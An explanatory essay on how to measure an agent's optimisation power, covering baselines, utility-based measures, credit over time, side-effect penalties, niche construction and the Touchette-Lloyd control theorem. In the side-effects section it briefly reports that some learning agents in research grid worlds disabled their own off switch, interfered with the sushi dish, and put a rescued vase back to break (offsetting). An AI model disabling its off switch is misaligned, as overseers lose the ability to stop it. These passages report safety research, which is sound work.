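*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how far an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal, not how much the behaviour achieves. In the paper's example, a mouse can move towards or away from some cheese. The paper models how the mouse would move if it were trying to get the cheese, and scores the mouse by how well this model predicts what it does. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. With two possible moves, the highest possible score is 1 bit, however much the mouse needs the cheese.

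### Can an experiment fix the baseline?

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The room can be tidy or untidy, and MacDermott believes the probability that it would be tidy without the robot is 1/2048. The robot tidies it, which scores −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits.

MacDermott was replying to the objection that if optimisation power measures how surprising a result is, the robot will seem to have none to someone who fully understands it. MacDermott's reply is that the 11 bits come from beliefs about the room without the robot, which don't change when we learn how the robot works.

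The robot's score does change when we learn more about the room. If we come to think that the room had only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming tidy, the score rises to 20 bits. If the room followed deterministic laws, someone who knew everything about it would put that chance at either 0, which gives the robot an infinite score, or 1, which gives it a score of zero. So the objection is partly right, because in a deterministic world any finite positive score depends on somebody's ignorance, though about the room and not about the robot.

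One commenter hopes to avoid this dependence by counting a system as objectively optimised when its Kolmogorov complexity falls, as when water freezes into an ice cube. The commenter was still working out the mathematics. Complexity alone can't replace optimisation power, because it doesn't depend on goals, and an agent may want a more complex result, as someone does when shuffling a new pack of cards.

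MacDermott offers an experiment for anyone who distrusts imagined alternatives. The experimenter sets up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and records what happens. The baseline is the share of rooms that become tidy without the robot.

Comparing with runs without the agent is a good answer where it is practical, but small probabilities take many runs to estimate. If the room never becomes tidy in 100 runs without the robot, we can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 3%, which supports a score of at least 5 bits. Supporting 11 bits would take about 6,000 runs in which the room never becomes tidy. Some histories can't be rerun at all, such as that of a valley without its settlers.

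The experimenter also has to decide whether to compare the robot with an empty room or a switched-off robot, how long to wait, and how similar the messes must be. In a deterministic world, identical rooms would give the same result every time, so the probabilities come from the differences the experimenter allows between rooms. Running the experiment makes these choices explicit, and other people can repeat it.

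### Removing the agent from the picture

Demski raises a different difficulty, using an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will reach the airport, but not which turns the friend will take. The natural baseline is a friend who turns at random at every junction, but it conflicts with your beliefs. You believe you will arrive on time whichever way the friend turns, because the friend knows the way.

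To construct the baseline, you have to forget that the friend is a capable agent but remember the streets, the car and the traffic. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to find what to forget. You can then use Yudkowsky's measure to check whether a suspected agent is one, but not to find agents.

How much this matters depends on the case. It is easy to take a robot out of a room, but much less clear what to take out to measure a company's optimisation power, because its staff, buildings and customers would still exist without it and be doing something else.

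A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* replied that we often don't need to forget anything, because our earlier expectations can serve as the baseline, as when you climb a hill expecting a forest and see a grid of suburban houses. For agents we already know about, the commenter thinks imagining a typical person in their place works well enough. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that there was a satisfying mathematical version without some way of detecting agents. The commenter also suggested averaging over every trajectory the system could follow, which dilutes the agent's contribution instead of removing it. But somebody would still have to choose a path law, a probability distribution over whole histories.

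Demski's own proposal uses the observer as the standard of comparison. One set of beliefs, P₁, endorses another, P₂, on a question X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p,

which means that on learning P₂'s probability for X, P₁ would adopt it. Suppose Alice and Bob both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and then Bob looks at it. Alice will now endorse Bob's belief, because she knows that it is connected with how the coin fell. Demski extends the idea from beliefs to choices, and suggests that we perceive agency in something when it is better at some task than we are.

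This test does not require deleting the agent, but it doesn't provide a scale. A commenter showed this with an example of three advisers who know something about a hidden coin. Y guesses correctly three times in four, Z guesses correctly 99 times in 100, and X reports only whether Z is wrong. You would follow Y over X, since X's report alone gives no information about the coin, and you would follow Z over Y. But if you could consult both Z and X, you would reject Z's guess whenever X reported an error. So Z beats Y and Y beats X, but Z does not beat X, and no single number per adviser can represent that. Another worry is that children are clearly agents, even though adults do most things better. Demski answers that children still surprise us in pursuing their goals, and that we can also judge them from the viewpoint of an observer with less time or data.

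### What if utilities count?

Even with an agreed baseline, Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes, and an order isn't always enough to choose between gambles. Suppose an agent prefers E to D, D to C, C to B, and B to A. The order doesn't determine whether a 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of B is better than a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of A. That depends on how much better each outcome is, which a utility function represents.

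MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore looked for a measure that uses utilities. They first tried scoring an outcome by the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, the best one supplies 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. They rejected this measure because it is sensitive to outcomes that can't happen. Adding an impossible and terrible outcome raises the score towards Yudkowsky's, although they wrote that it could make the score arbitrarily low. With an impossible outcome worth −1,000, the share falls to 1,004/3,007 and the score rises to 1.58 bits. Their objection still holds, because an outcome that can't happen has nearly doubled the score.

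John Wentworth converts utilities into probabilities so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of a description in bits. But here a bit is just a unit of utility. Multiplying every utility by 10 would leave the agent's preferences unchanged but multiply the differences in bits between its actions by 10.

In a follow-up the same year, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out what a good measure should do. It compares a baseline distribution over outcomes, p, with the distribution that results from the agent's action, q, using a utility function, u. Their first six desiderata are:

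- Continuity: the score varies continuously with p, q and u.
- Scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Translation: adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
- Zero: the score is 0 if expected utility is the same under q as under p.
- Strict monotonicity: a higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: if the agent picks one of two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

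They add an informal seventh, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular should not just repeat expected utility.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes an action might have, fails three of the six conditions. It fails the zero condition because it gives the blind courier an average of 3/8 of a bit for doing no better than chance. It fails strict monotonicity in the example where three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while one that gives an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The measure also isn't continuous. As the middle outcome's value rises towards 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits, then drops to 0.58 when the two are tied.

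The first six desiderata can all hold together, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that they leave almost no room for anything new. By convex-linearity, the score must be the expected value, under q, of some number f(x) attached to each outcome x. By strict monotonicity, f must rank all gambles in the same order as u. A standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that f is just u multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The zero condition fixes the constant, leaving

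score = α × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p),

where α is positive and can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the agent does.

Suppose delivering the parcel to the right room is worth 1, delivering it to any other room is worth 0, and α is set by dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. A courier who raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/2 then scores 0.375, and a perfect courier scores 0.875. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested dividing instead by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which gives scores of 1.1 and 2.6. The choice of divisor doesn't affect how the measure ranks two actions in the same situation.

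The proof doesn't rule out a useful choice of α, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge. It also isn't obvious that a good measure should meet all six conditions. One commenter questioned strict monotonicity by imagining someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or commit an armed robbery and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity requires it to score higher, even though the robbery is harder to carry out. The condition is therefore unsuitable if optimisation power is meant to measure difficulty.

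### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity instead. His measure begins with some way of measuring how much an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal. The agent's score is the least disturbance of the baseline that would achieve at least the same expected utility. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

score = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with an expected utility at least as high as under q.

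A courier gets no extra credit for changing which wrong rooms the parcel might end up in, because that doesn't make the right room more likely. The smallest disturbance that raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/2 keeps the seven wrong rooms equally likely. The score is then (1/8) × log₂(1/4) + (7/8) × log₂(7/4), or about 0.46 bits. The next table compares this with two other measures.

| Chance of the right room | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | Gain in expected utility | Garrabrant's measure |
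|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.375 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1/2 | 1.5 bits | 0.375 | 0.46 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.7 bits | 0.775 | 2.38 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.97 bits | 0.865 | 5.27 bits |
| 1 | 3 bits | 0.875 | infinite |

Garrabrant's score grows without limit as success approaches certainty. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% adds almost 3 bits, and so does every further tenfold cut. This may suit tasks where reliability is hard to achieve, but it also gives a perfect courier the same infinite score whether the building has eight rooms or eight million.

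When an action lowers expected utility, Garrabrant's formula gives 0, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a negative part that measures the least disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to the baseline. For example, a courier who never finds the right room scores about −0.19 bits. They prove that the measure with this addition meets the first five conditions.

Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear, so it applies only to a whole distribution of results and can't assign a number of bits to a particular delivery. A courier who succeeds seven times in eight scores 2.1 bits, and a blind one scores 0. If a coin toss decides which of them takes the parcel, the chance of success is 1/2 and the score is 0.46 bits, well below the 1.05 average of their separate scores. Yudkowsky's measure can be calculated for each result and then averaged.

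Garrabrant's measure also depends little on how rare success was under the baseline. Suppose the robot tidies the room only half the time. It scores an average of 5.5 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, because a tidy room had a baseline probability of 1/2048. It scores 0.99 bits on Garrabrant's, and would score only 1 bit if the room had no chance of becoming tidy by itself. Most of the score on Garrabrant's measure comes from how much the robot reduces the chance of failure, which it roughly halves.

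Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would make the score reflect rarity again. The half-reliable robot would then score 4.5 bits and a perfectly reliable one 11, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. But if the baseline gave a tidy room zero probability, any robot that ever succeeded would score infinity, however often it failed.

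## Who gets the credit when one action changes all later conditions?

The courier in the earlier examples delivered a single parcel and left the building as it was. Now suppose that one parcel arrives each day for ten days, and that a parcel left to chance reaches the right room with probability 1/8, independently on each day. Three couriers do this job in different ways:

- The carrier takes every parcel to the right room by hand.
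- The builder spends day 1 installing a chute, and that day's parcel goes to a wrong room. From day 2 the chute delivers every parcel, and the builder does nothing more.
- The saboteur spends day 1 taking down the signs and opening up 120 storerooms, and that day's parcel also goes to a wrong room. A parcel left to chance could now end up in any of 128 rooms. From day 2 the saboteur takes every parcel to the right room by hand.

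We can score each day in bits against one of two baselines and add up the scores. The original baseline is 1/8, the chance of delivery before the courier arrived. The updated baseline is the chance that today's parcel would arrive if the courier did nothing today.

| | Deliveries | Original baseline | Updated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 bits | 10 × 3 = 30 bits |
| Builder | 9 | 9 × 3 = 27 bits | 9 × 0 = 0 bits |
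| Saboteur | 9 | 9 × 3 = 27 bits | 9 × 7 = 63 bits |

The original baseline gives the builder and the saboteur the same score, although the builder improved the building and the saboteur made it worse. The updated baseline wrongly ranks the saboteur higher. Once the chute is there, the parcels would arrive anyway, so the builder gets no credit for them. The saboteur gets 7 bits a day, including 4 for overcoming a difficulty it created.

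We should update the baseline when somebody else changed the building. A newcomer who takes over from the saboteur and finds the right room among 128 has done something harder than the carrier did. A newcomer who takes over from the builder and just watches the chute has done nothing, but would score 3 bits a day on the original baseline for deliveries the builder made possible. So an agent's baseline should include the changes others have made but not the agent's own. To apply that rule, we have to know who made which change.

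### Do the daily scores add up?

Adding the daily scores treats the job as ten separate results. We can also treat it as one result and rank whole runs by the number of deliveries. The carrier still scores 30 bits, because chance would produce ten deliveries with probability (1/8)^10, or 2^(−30). But nine deliveries now score less than 27 bits. The probability of at least nine is

10 × (1/8)^9 × (7/8) + (1/8)^10 = 71/2^30,

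which gives 30 − log₂ 71, or about 23.85 bits. A score of 27 bits would be right for succeeding on nine days named in advance. Ranking by the number of deliveries makes a miss on any of the ten days equally good, so chance has more ways to do as well.

The difference matters more for the blind courier, because adding daily scores credits its luck again each day. Its average of 3/8 of a bit a day adds up to 37.5 bits over a hundred days, more than the carrier scores in ten days. If we score the hundred days as one run, its average score for the whole run is below 1.45 bits. The same limit holds for a run of any length, because chance produces a score of k bits or more with probability at most 2^(−k).

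Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* (2023) defines a measure of progress that does add up. Let p(x) be the baseline probability of a state at least as good as x. Moving from state x to state y then scores

log₂ (p(x)/p(y)).

If the system goes from x to y and then to z, p(y) cancels when we add the scores for the two steps, so the total depends only on where the system started and ended. This works only if the probabilities come from the same distribution throughout, as Altair points out, so it fails if the baseline changes every day.

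When we apply this to the parcels, the state is the number of deliveries so far, and we use the distribution of the final number under chance. The carrier's ten deliveries then add up to 30 bits, but their shares are very unequal, even though the carrier did the same thing every day. The first delivery gets 0.44 bits, because at least one delivery in ten days would probably happen by chance anyway, and the tenth gets 6.15.

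The measure also gives the builder no credit for day 1. Altair doesn't rank a state higher for leading to a better one later. If the goal is to have rock samples safely back on Earth, samples in a rocket ready to leave a distant planet rank no higher than samples destroyed in an explosion. Altair notes that one could calculate the expected value of what a state will lead to, but that this would first require ranking the states themselves.

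### After the courier leaves

If all three couriers stay, the carrier is one delivery ahead of the builder on day 10 and still one ahead on day 1,000, so a longer period alone doesn't help the builder. The comparison changes if we remove all three on day 11 and keep counting until day 20. The chute keeps delivering, but each of the carrier's parcels goes back to a 1/8 chance of being delivered, and each of the saboteur's has a 1/128 chance. The table shows scores for whole runs against the original baseline. It assumes the most likely numbers of deliveries after the removal, which are one for the carrier and none for the saboteur.

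| | Deliveries by day 10 | Score | Deliveries by day 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 10 | 30 bits | 11 | 17.2 bits |
| Builder | 9 | 23.85 bits | 19 | 52.9 bits |
| Saboteur | 9 | 23.85 bits | 9 | 11.5 bits |

Removing the couriers separates the scores of the builder and the saboteur, which were tied on day 10. It also lowers the carrier's score from 30 bits to 17.2, although the carrier did nothing wrong, because eleven deliveries in twenty days are more likely than ten in ten.

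We can avoid several of these problems by crediting each day's work with the change it makes to the expected total. This is the number of deliveries to expect over the whole period if the courier does nothing from then on. Before anyone starts, the expected total for ten days is 1.25. The builder's first day raises it to 9, for a credit of 7.75, and the later days add nothing. The saboteur's first day lowers it to 0.07, for a credit of −1.18, and each later day adds 0.99. The carrier gets 0.875 every day. The credits total 8.75 for the carrier and 7.75 for each of the others, which in each case equals the courier's deliveries minus 1.25.

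The credits add up even though the default changes, because each day starts from the expectation at the end of the previous day. If we count to day 20 and remove the couriers on day 11, the carrier still gets credit for 8.75 deliveries, the builder for 16.5 and the saboteur for 6.6. But these scores are in deliveries, not bits, so they don't measure how improbable a result was. They also depend on a forecast for the whole period, and somebody has to choose when that period ends.

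### Baselines in research on side effects

AI safety researchers face a similar choice of baseline when they try to stop agents from doing damage on the way to a goal. An agent that gets a reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty, so that the agent's total reward at each step is

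r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three choices of s′.

The starting-state baseline, which is the state in which the agent began, causes trouble when the environment changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the sushi is eaten, nobody can undo it, so an agent with this baseline can have a reason to take the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

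The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start, like the original baseline for the parcels. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to take the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. So the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

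The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. This resembles the updated baseline for the parcels. The agent is penalised only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to put the vase back. In the experiments, every penalty that used this baseline performed well on the vase task, while several that used the inaction baseline led to offsetting.

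However, when an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the damage comes later, and by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The stepwise baseline therefore needs an inaction rollout, which is a forecast of what will follow if the agent does nothing more. The researchers compare the rollout from the agent's new state with the rollout from the state it would have reached by skipping the action. Crediting the builder on day 1 for later deliveries relies on the same comparison.

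Rollouts still miss some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, the agent does close the door, because the vase would have been intact if the agent had stayed at home.

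Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. They recommend using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. An agent rewarded for each moment the vase is intact has a reason not to put it back on the belt.

Measuring achievement is easier in this respect, because the measure includes a ranking of outcomes. It can lower the agent's score for opening the door and raise it for closing it. A penalty for side effects has no ranking to separate good changes from bad ones, so lasting improvements are hard to handle. The 2018 paper considers penalising every change in what the agent could still achieve, which can discourage desirable changes as well as harmful ones. It also considers penalising only losses. That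 leaves the agent free to build a chute, but when this penalty was combined with the inaction baseline, some agents disabled their own off switch.

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Suppose a future goal would take 10 steps to reach by default, and each step of delay reduces its value by 1%. The agent's reward for that goal is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If its actions put the goal 20 steps away, the reward falls to 0.82. If they put it 2 steps away, the reward stays at 0.90, because Krakovna and colleagues cap it at what the default would allow. The cap removes the reason to take the sushi, but it also means this part of the reward gives nothing extra for lasting improvements.

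The cap worked in the experiments. An agent that learned an approximate version of the reward interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the cap and 0.05 times with it. The test worlds were very small, though, and the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

Chance creates another difficulty. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's world with one in which chance events turn out the same way, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. The ten-day scores avoid the problem by using probabilities, so they don't show whether a particular parcel would have arrived anyway.

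Doing nothing is an odd default for a driver on a winding road, as it is for the pilot of a plane, because the car would crash. The 2018 paper points out that this default can hide damage. Spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with a crash, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalise it. A driver who chose that road resembles the saboteur, who also gets credit each day for overcoming a danger they created.

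### Scoring the whole system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) avoids dividing credit between an agent and its environment by treating both as one physical system. It describes an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. For a ball in a valley, the basin contains every position in the valley and the target is the bottom. If someone pushes the ball partway up the slope, it rolls back.

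A team building a house is another example, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the team puts it back. A satellite in orbit doesn't qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle of water with its cap on doesn't qualify either. The cap keeps the water in a small set of places, but a drop moved outside has no tendency to return, so the basin is no larger than the target.

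Flint describes such systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Retargetability is whether a tiny change, such as altering a few bits in a robot's memory, can give the system a new target.

In the parcel example, the target is to have each parcel in the right room. If someone moves a parcel to the wrong room, the carrier can take it back, but the chute can't. If someone removes the courier, deliveries return to the chance rate in the carrier's building, continue in the builder's, and almost stop in the saboteur's. The builder has made deliveries robust to its absence, the kind of persistent change it got no credit for under the updated baseline.

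These comparisons don't give a single score. In a follow-up draft, *The optimization toolbox*, Altair doubts that there is one intuitive measure of robustness, because a system can be disturbed in many different ways. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a short wiki entry, explains that an ordering of states shows whether a system is improving, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

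Time also matters, because any closed system eventually runs out of energy and decays. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking whether the system tends towards its target up to some time T. If we remove the carrier on day 11, the building with the carrier in it counts as an optimising system for deliveries when T is day 10, but not when T is day 20.

### What can we still say about the agent alone?

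Flint thinks the question of which part of a system is doing the optimising may have no answer, and compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". A person needs a working liver to earn money, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimiser of money. A tree grows towards its full size and can even regrow from a stump, but no part of it is an optimiser acting on another part.

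This is convincing for trees and livers, but less so for robots. Flint also compares a ball in a valley with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. The robot can get the ball past a barrier that would otherwise stop it. The additional disturbances the system can withstand are a reasonable measure of the robot's contribution. But to find them we have to compare the system with and without the robot, so we again have to choose a baseline.

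Altair proposes to locate an optimiser by disturbing one part of a system at a time. The draft's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If changing certain cells ruins the result, the optimiser is in those cells. This rule has exceptions. A change in an empty region could launch a pattern that later destroys the optimiser, as an asteroid might, even though the region was not part of the optimiser. In the builder's case, the test locates the optimiser in the builder on the morning of day 1 and in the chute on day 2.

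Removal tests can also miss an optimiser completely. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* criticises definitions under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal would be achieved less well without the system. Filan adapts thought experiments philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In a parcel version, a carrier delivers every parcel, but a reliable colleague would take over if the carrier failed. Removing the carrier therefore changes nothing. Similarly, if a colleague would have installed the same chute on day 2, the builder's credit falls from 7.75 deliveries to 0.875. Those figures correctly measure the difference the builder made, but having a colleague ready to step in doesn't make the builder less skilled.

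We can learn more about an agent's skill by moving it to other environments. A critical review of *The ground of optimization* argues that an agent must be able to learn as well as optimise, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The chute works in only one building, but a good builder could study the layout of another and install a different chute there. Legg and Hutter's average over many environments measures how capable the builder is, but not how much credit the builder deserves for the first building's success.

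The builder and the saboteur have identical records, a miss on day 1 and nine successes afterwards, so we can't tell them apart by the course of events either. Altair suggests that a trajectory that gets worse before it gets better, as when an agent invests, could be a sign that an agent is present, and both records fit that pattern. To distinguish them, we need to know what would have happened if each had stopped.

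### Niche construction

Biologists have a long-running debate about similar questions, because organisms also change the conditions in which they and their descendants live. Beavers build dams, and earthworms alter the soil. The biologist Richard Lewontin expressed the issue in 1983 with two pairs of equations, in which O stands for the organism and E for its environment. The traditional picture is

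dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E).

Organisms change in response to their environment, while the environment changes according to its own rules. Lewontin replaced the second equation with

dE/dt = g(O, E),

so that each now affects how the other changes. In the traditional picture, one can work out the whole future of the environment first and then ask how organisms adapt to it. In Lewontin's picture, one has to solve the two equations together.

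John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed this idea into niche construction theory. They use the term "ecological inheritance" for the altered conditions that organisms leave to later generations. A young beaver inherits its parents' genes and may also inherit their pond. Ecological inheritance doesn't require kinship, since any animal that moves into the pond is affected by it. It can also be harmful, as when a population exhausts its food supply.

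In 1996, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman published a mathematical model in which one gene affects how much organisms improve a resource, and the resource affects selection on another gene. A simplified version shows why the timing matters. Suppose every member of a population starts improving the soil, and soil quality, from 0 to 1, is the average effort over the last 20 generations. Variant A leaves 10% fewer offspring than its rival when quality is 0 and 10% more when quality is 1, and the difference changes linearly in between.

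If A starts at half the population, it first falls to about 36% after ten generations, because the soil still reflects generations that did no work. It doesn't get back above half until the 22nd generation. If everyone stops working once the soil is fully improved, A keeps its advantage for another ten generations. The work of earlier generations causes this spread, just as the builder causes the deliveries on day 15, but someone who looked only at current behaviour would conclude that A spreads because the population is idle.

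Biologists disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right. Sceptics reserve the term for processes that directly change gene frequencies, such as natural selection, mutation and migration. In their view, a dam changes the environment, and selection then changes the beavers. Advocates reply that organisms change their environments in systematic ways, so treating those changes as background leaves out part of the cause. In a 2014 paper, *The Niche Construction Perspective*, Laland and a group of sceptics set out their disagreements and traced some of them to different uses of terms such as "evolutionary process".

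The numbers for variant A are the same on either view, so the model can't settle that part of the dispute. It matters more whether selection favoured an activity because of its effects on the environment. Richard Dawkins distinguishes niche construction, such as a dam that benefits the builder's own genes, from niche change, which is only a by-product. In the soil example, suppose that improving the soil reduces an organism's offspring by 1%, and that workers and idlers share the benefits equally. If workers start at half the population, they fall to about 27% after a hundred generations, however much the better soil helps everyone. Selection acts against their work even if its effect on the environment is large and lasting.

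## What does a fall in the environment's entropy show about the agent?

A courier who always brings a parcel to the same room makes the parcel's final location certain. An observer can measure this as a fall in entropy without knowing what the courier wants or which room is the right one. A large fall can also be evidence that the courier's actions depend on where the parcel starts. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that an agent can remove more than a certain amount of entropy only if its actions depend on the state of its environment. Each bit beyond that amount requires at least one bit of information about that state.

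### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state of the environment before the agent acts, A the action, and X′ the state afterwards. The environment law gives the probability of each X′ for every combination of X and A. A blind policy chooses A independently of X, so the mutual information I(X;A) is zero. A sighted policy makes A depend on X. (Engineers call the two open-loop and closed-loop control.) The theorem states that

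H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;A).

The left-hand side is the fall in entropy. B is the largest fall that any blind policy could cause under the same law, from any starting distribution over states. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the state and the agent's action.

If the entropy falls by more than B, the excess is a lower bound on I(X;A). An observer who knows the law can calculate this bound from the distributions of states before and after the agent acts, without seeing its actions or internal workings.

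In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the state is a single bit, and a controller can leave it alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is 0. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that reads it and flips every 1 removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), considers a controller with a faulty sensor. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time supplies only 0.53 bits of information, and the controller then removes the same amount of entropy.

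### The parcel's entropy

Suppose the parcel is equally likely to be in any of the eight rooms. The courier can go to one room and take whatever is there to the correct room. If the parcel is in a different room, it stays there. A courier who knows the parcel's location removes all 3 bits of entropy.

A blind courier might always go to room 5. A parcel that starts there or in the right room then ends up in the right room, and a parcel that starts anywhere else stays where it is. Merging two states in this way removes at most 1 bit of entropy, and it removes a full bit only if the parcel is certain to start in one of those two rooms and equally likely to start in either. If the parcel is equally likely to start in any of eight rooms, the merge removes 0.25 bits. Choosing a room at random is no better, since Touchette and Lloyd prove that some single action always does at least as well as any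 random mixture of actions. B is therefore 1, and by the theorem the successful courier's actions carry at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits about the parcel's place.

The courier needs slightly more than that. In seven cases out of eight it has to go to the parcel's room, but if the parcel is already in the right room, it can go anywhere. In that case, the policy that always succeeds with the least information picks one of the other seven rooms at random. Its actions carry (7/8) × log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.46, about the parcel's location.

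### The proof

The proof looks at one action at a time. Take only the occasions on which the courier goes to room 5. On those occasions, it does exactly what a blind courier who always went to room 5 would do. The parcel's starting distribution is narrower on those occasions, because the courier goes to room 5 mostly when the parcel is there, but B covers every starting distribution. So for each action a,

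H(X|a) − H(X′|a) ≤ B.

Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the courier takes them, gives

H(X|A) − H(X′|A) ≤ B.

Learning the action can't increase our average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|A), and therefore at least H(X|A) − B. It follows that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B,

and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A).

### Why B covers every starting distribution

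The forum post *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, shows that the theorem becomes false if the agent is compared with blind policies that start from the same distribution as the agent, even though that comparison seems fairer. The post's example uses strings of bits, but the same construction works for the parcel.

Suppose that whenever the courier goes to an empty room, a prankster moves the parcel to one of the seven wrong rooms at random. The parcel starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. A courier who can see which one uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. A blind courier with the same start can do no better than guess. Half the time the guess fails and the parcel could end up in any of the seven wrong rooms, so the entropy rises by 1.4 bits overall. The same-start version of the theorem would then require 1 ≤ −1.4 + 1, which is false.

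A blind courier in this building cannot lower the entropy from any starting distribution. At best, the courier keeps it from rising, as when the parcel always starts in room 5 and the courier always goes there. So B is 0, and the theorem correctly gives 1 ≤ 0 + 1. The prankster also makes the theorem more informative. A courier who always succeeds from eight equally likely rooms removes 3 bits, and the theorem now certifies all 3.

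In other cases the limit is loose. In another example from *Proof Explained*, the state is a string of five random bits. The string becomes 00000 if the agent guesses all of it correctly, and otherwise stays the same. An agent that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth removes 2.17 bits of entropy. B is 1, so the theorem guarantees only 1.17 bits of information about the string, although the agent's guesses carry 4. If we test the same agent only on strings that end in 1, it removes 4 bits of entropy and the theorem guarantees 3 bits of information. It can therefore help to observe an agent from several starting distributions.

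B can also be negative. In a chaotic system, where small differences between states grow, every available action may spread the possible states further apart. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every action adds at least λ bits of uncertainty per step, a controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to keep the entropy constant.

### What happens once there is a chute?

The builder's chute sends every parcel to the right room, wherever it would otherwise have landed. A courier who does nothing is following a blind policy, yet all 3 bits of entropy disappear. B is now 3, and no policy can remove more than that, so the theorem can't certify any information. This is true even if the courier still reads every label, though the building no longer needs a courier.

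The saboteur's building has 128 rooms, and a blind courier can still merge only two of them. B stays at 1, so the theorem certifies at least 6 bits of information when an agent removes 7 bits of entropy there. This is correct, because finding a parcel among 128 rooms takes more information than finding it among eight. But an agent can therefore increase what the theorem certifies by making its environment harder to control, and reduce it by making the environment easier to control.

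The builder of the chute also had to know how parcels enter the building and how they slide. The theorem doesn't count this knowledge, because I(X;A) is information about the state, and the law the builder understood is the same for every policy in the comparison. Installing the chute even counts as a blind action, since the builder would have done the same thing whichever room the parcel was in.

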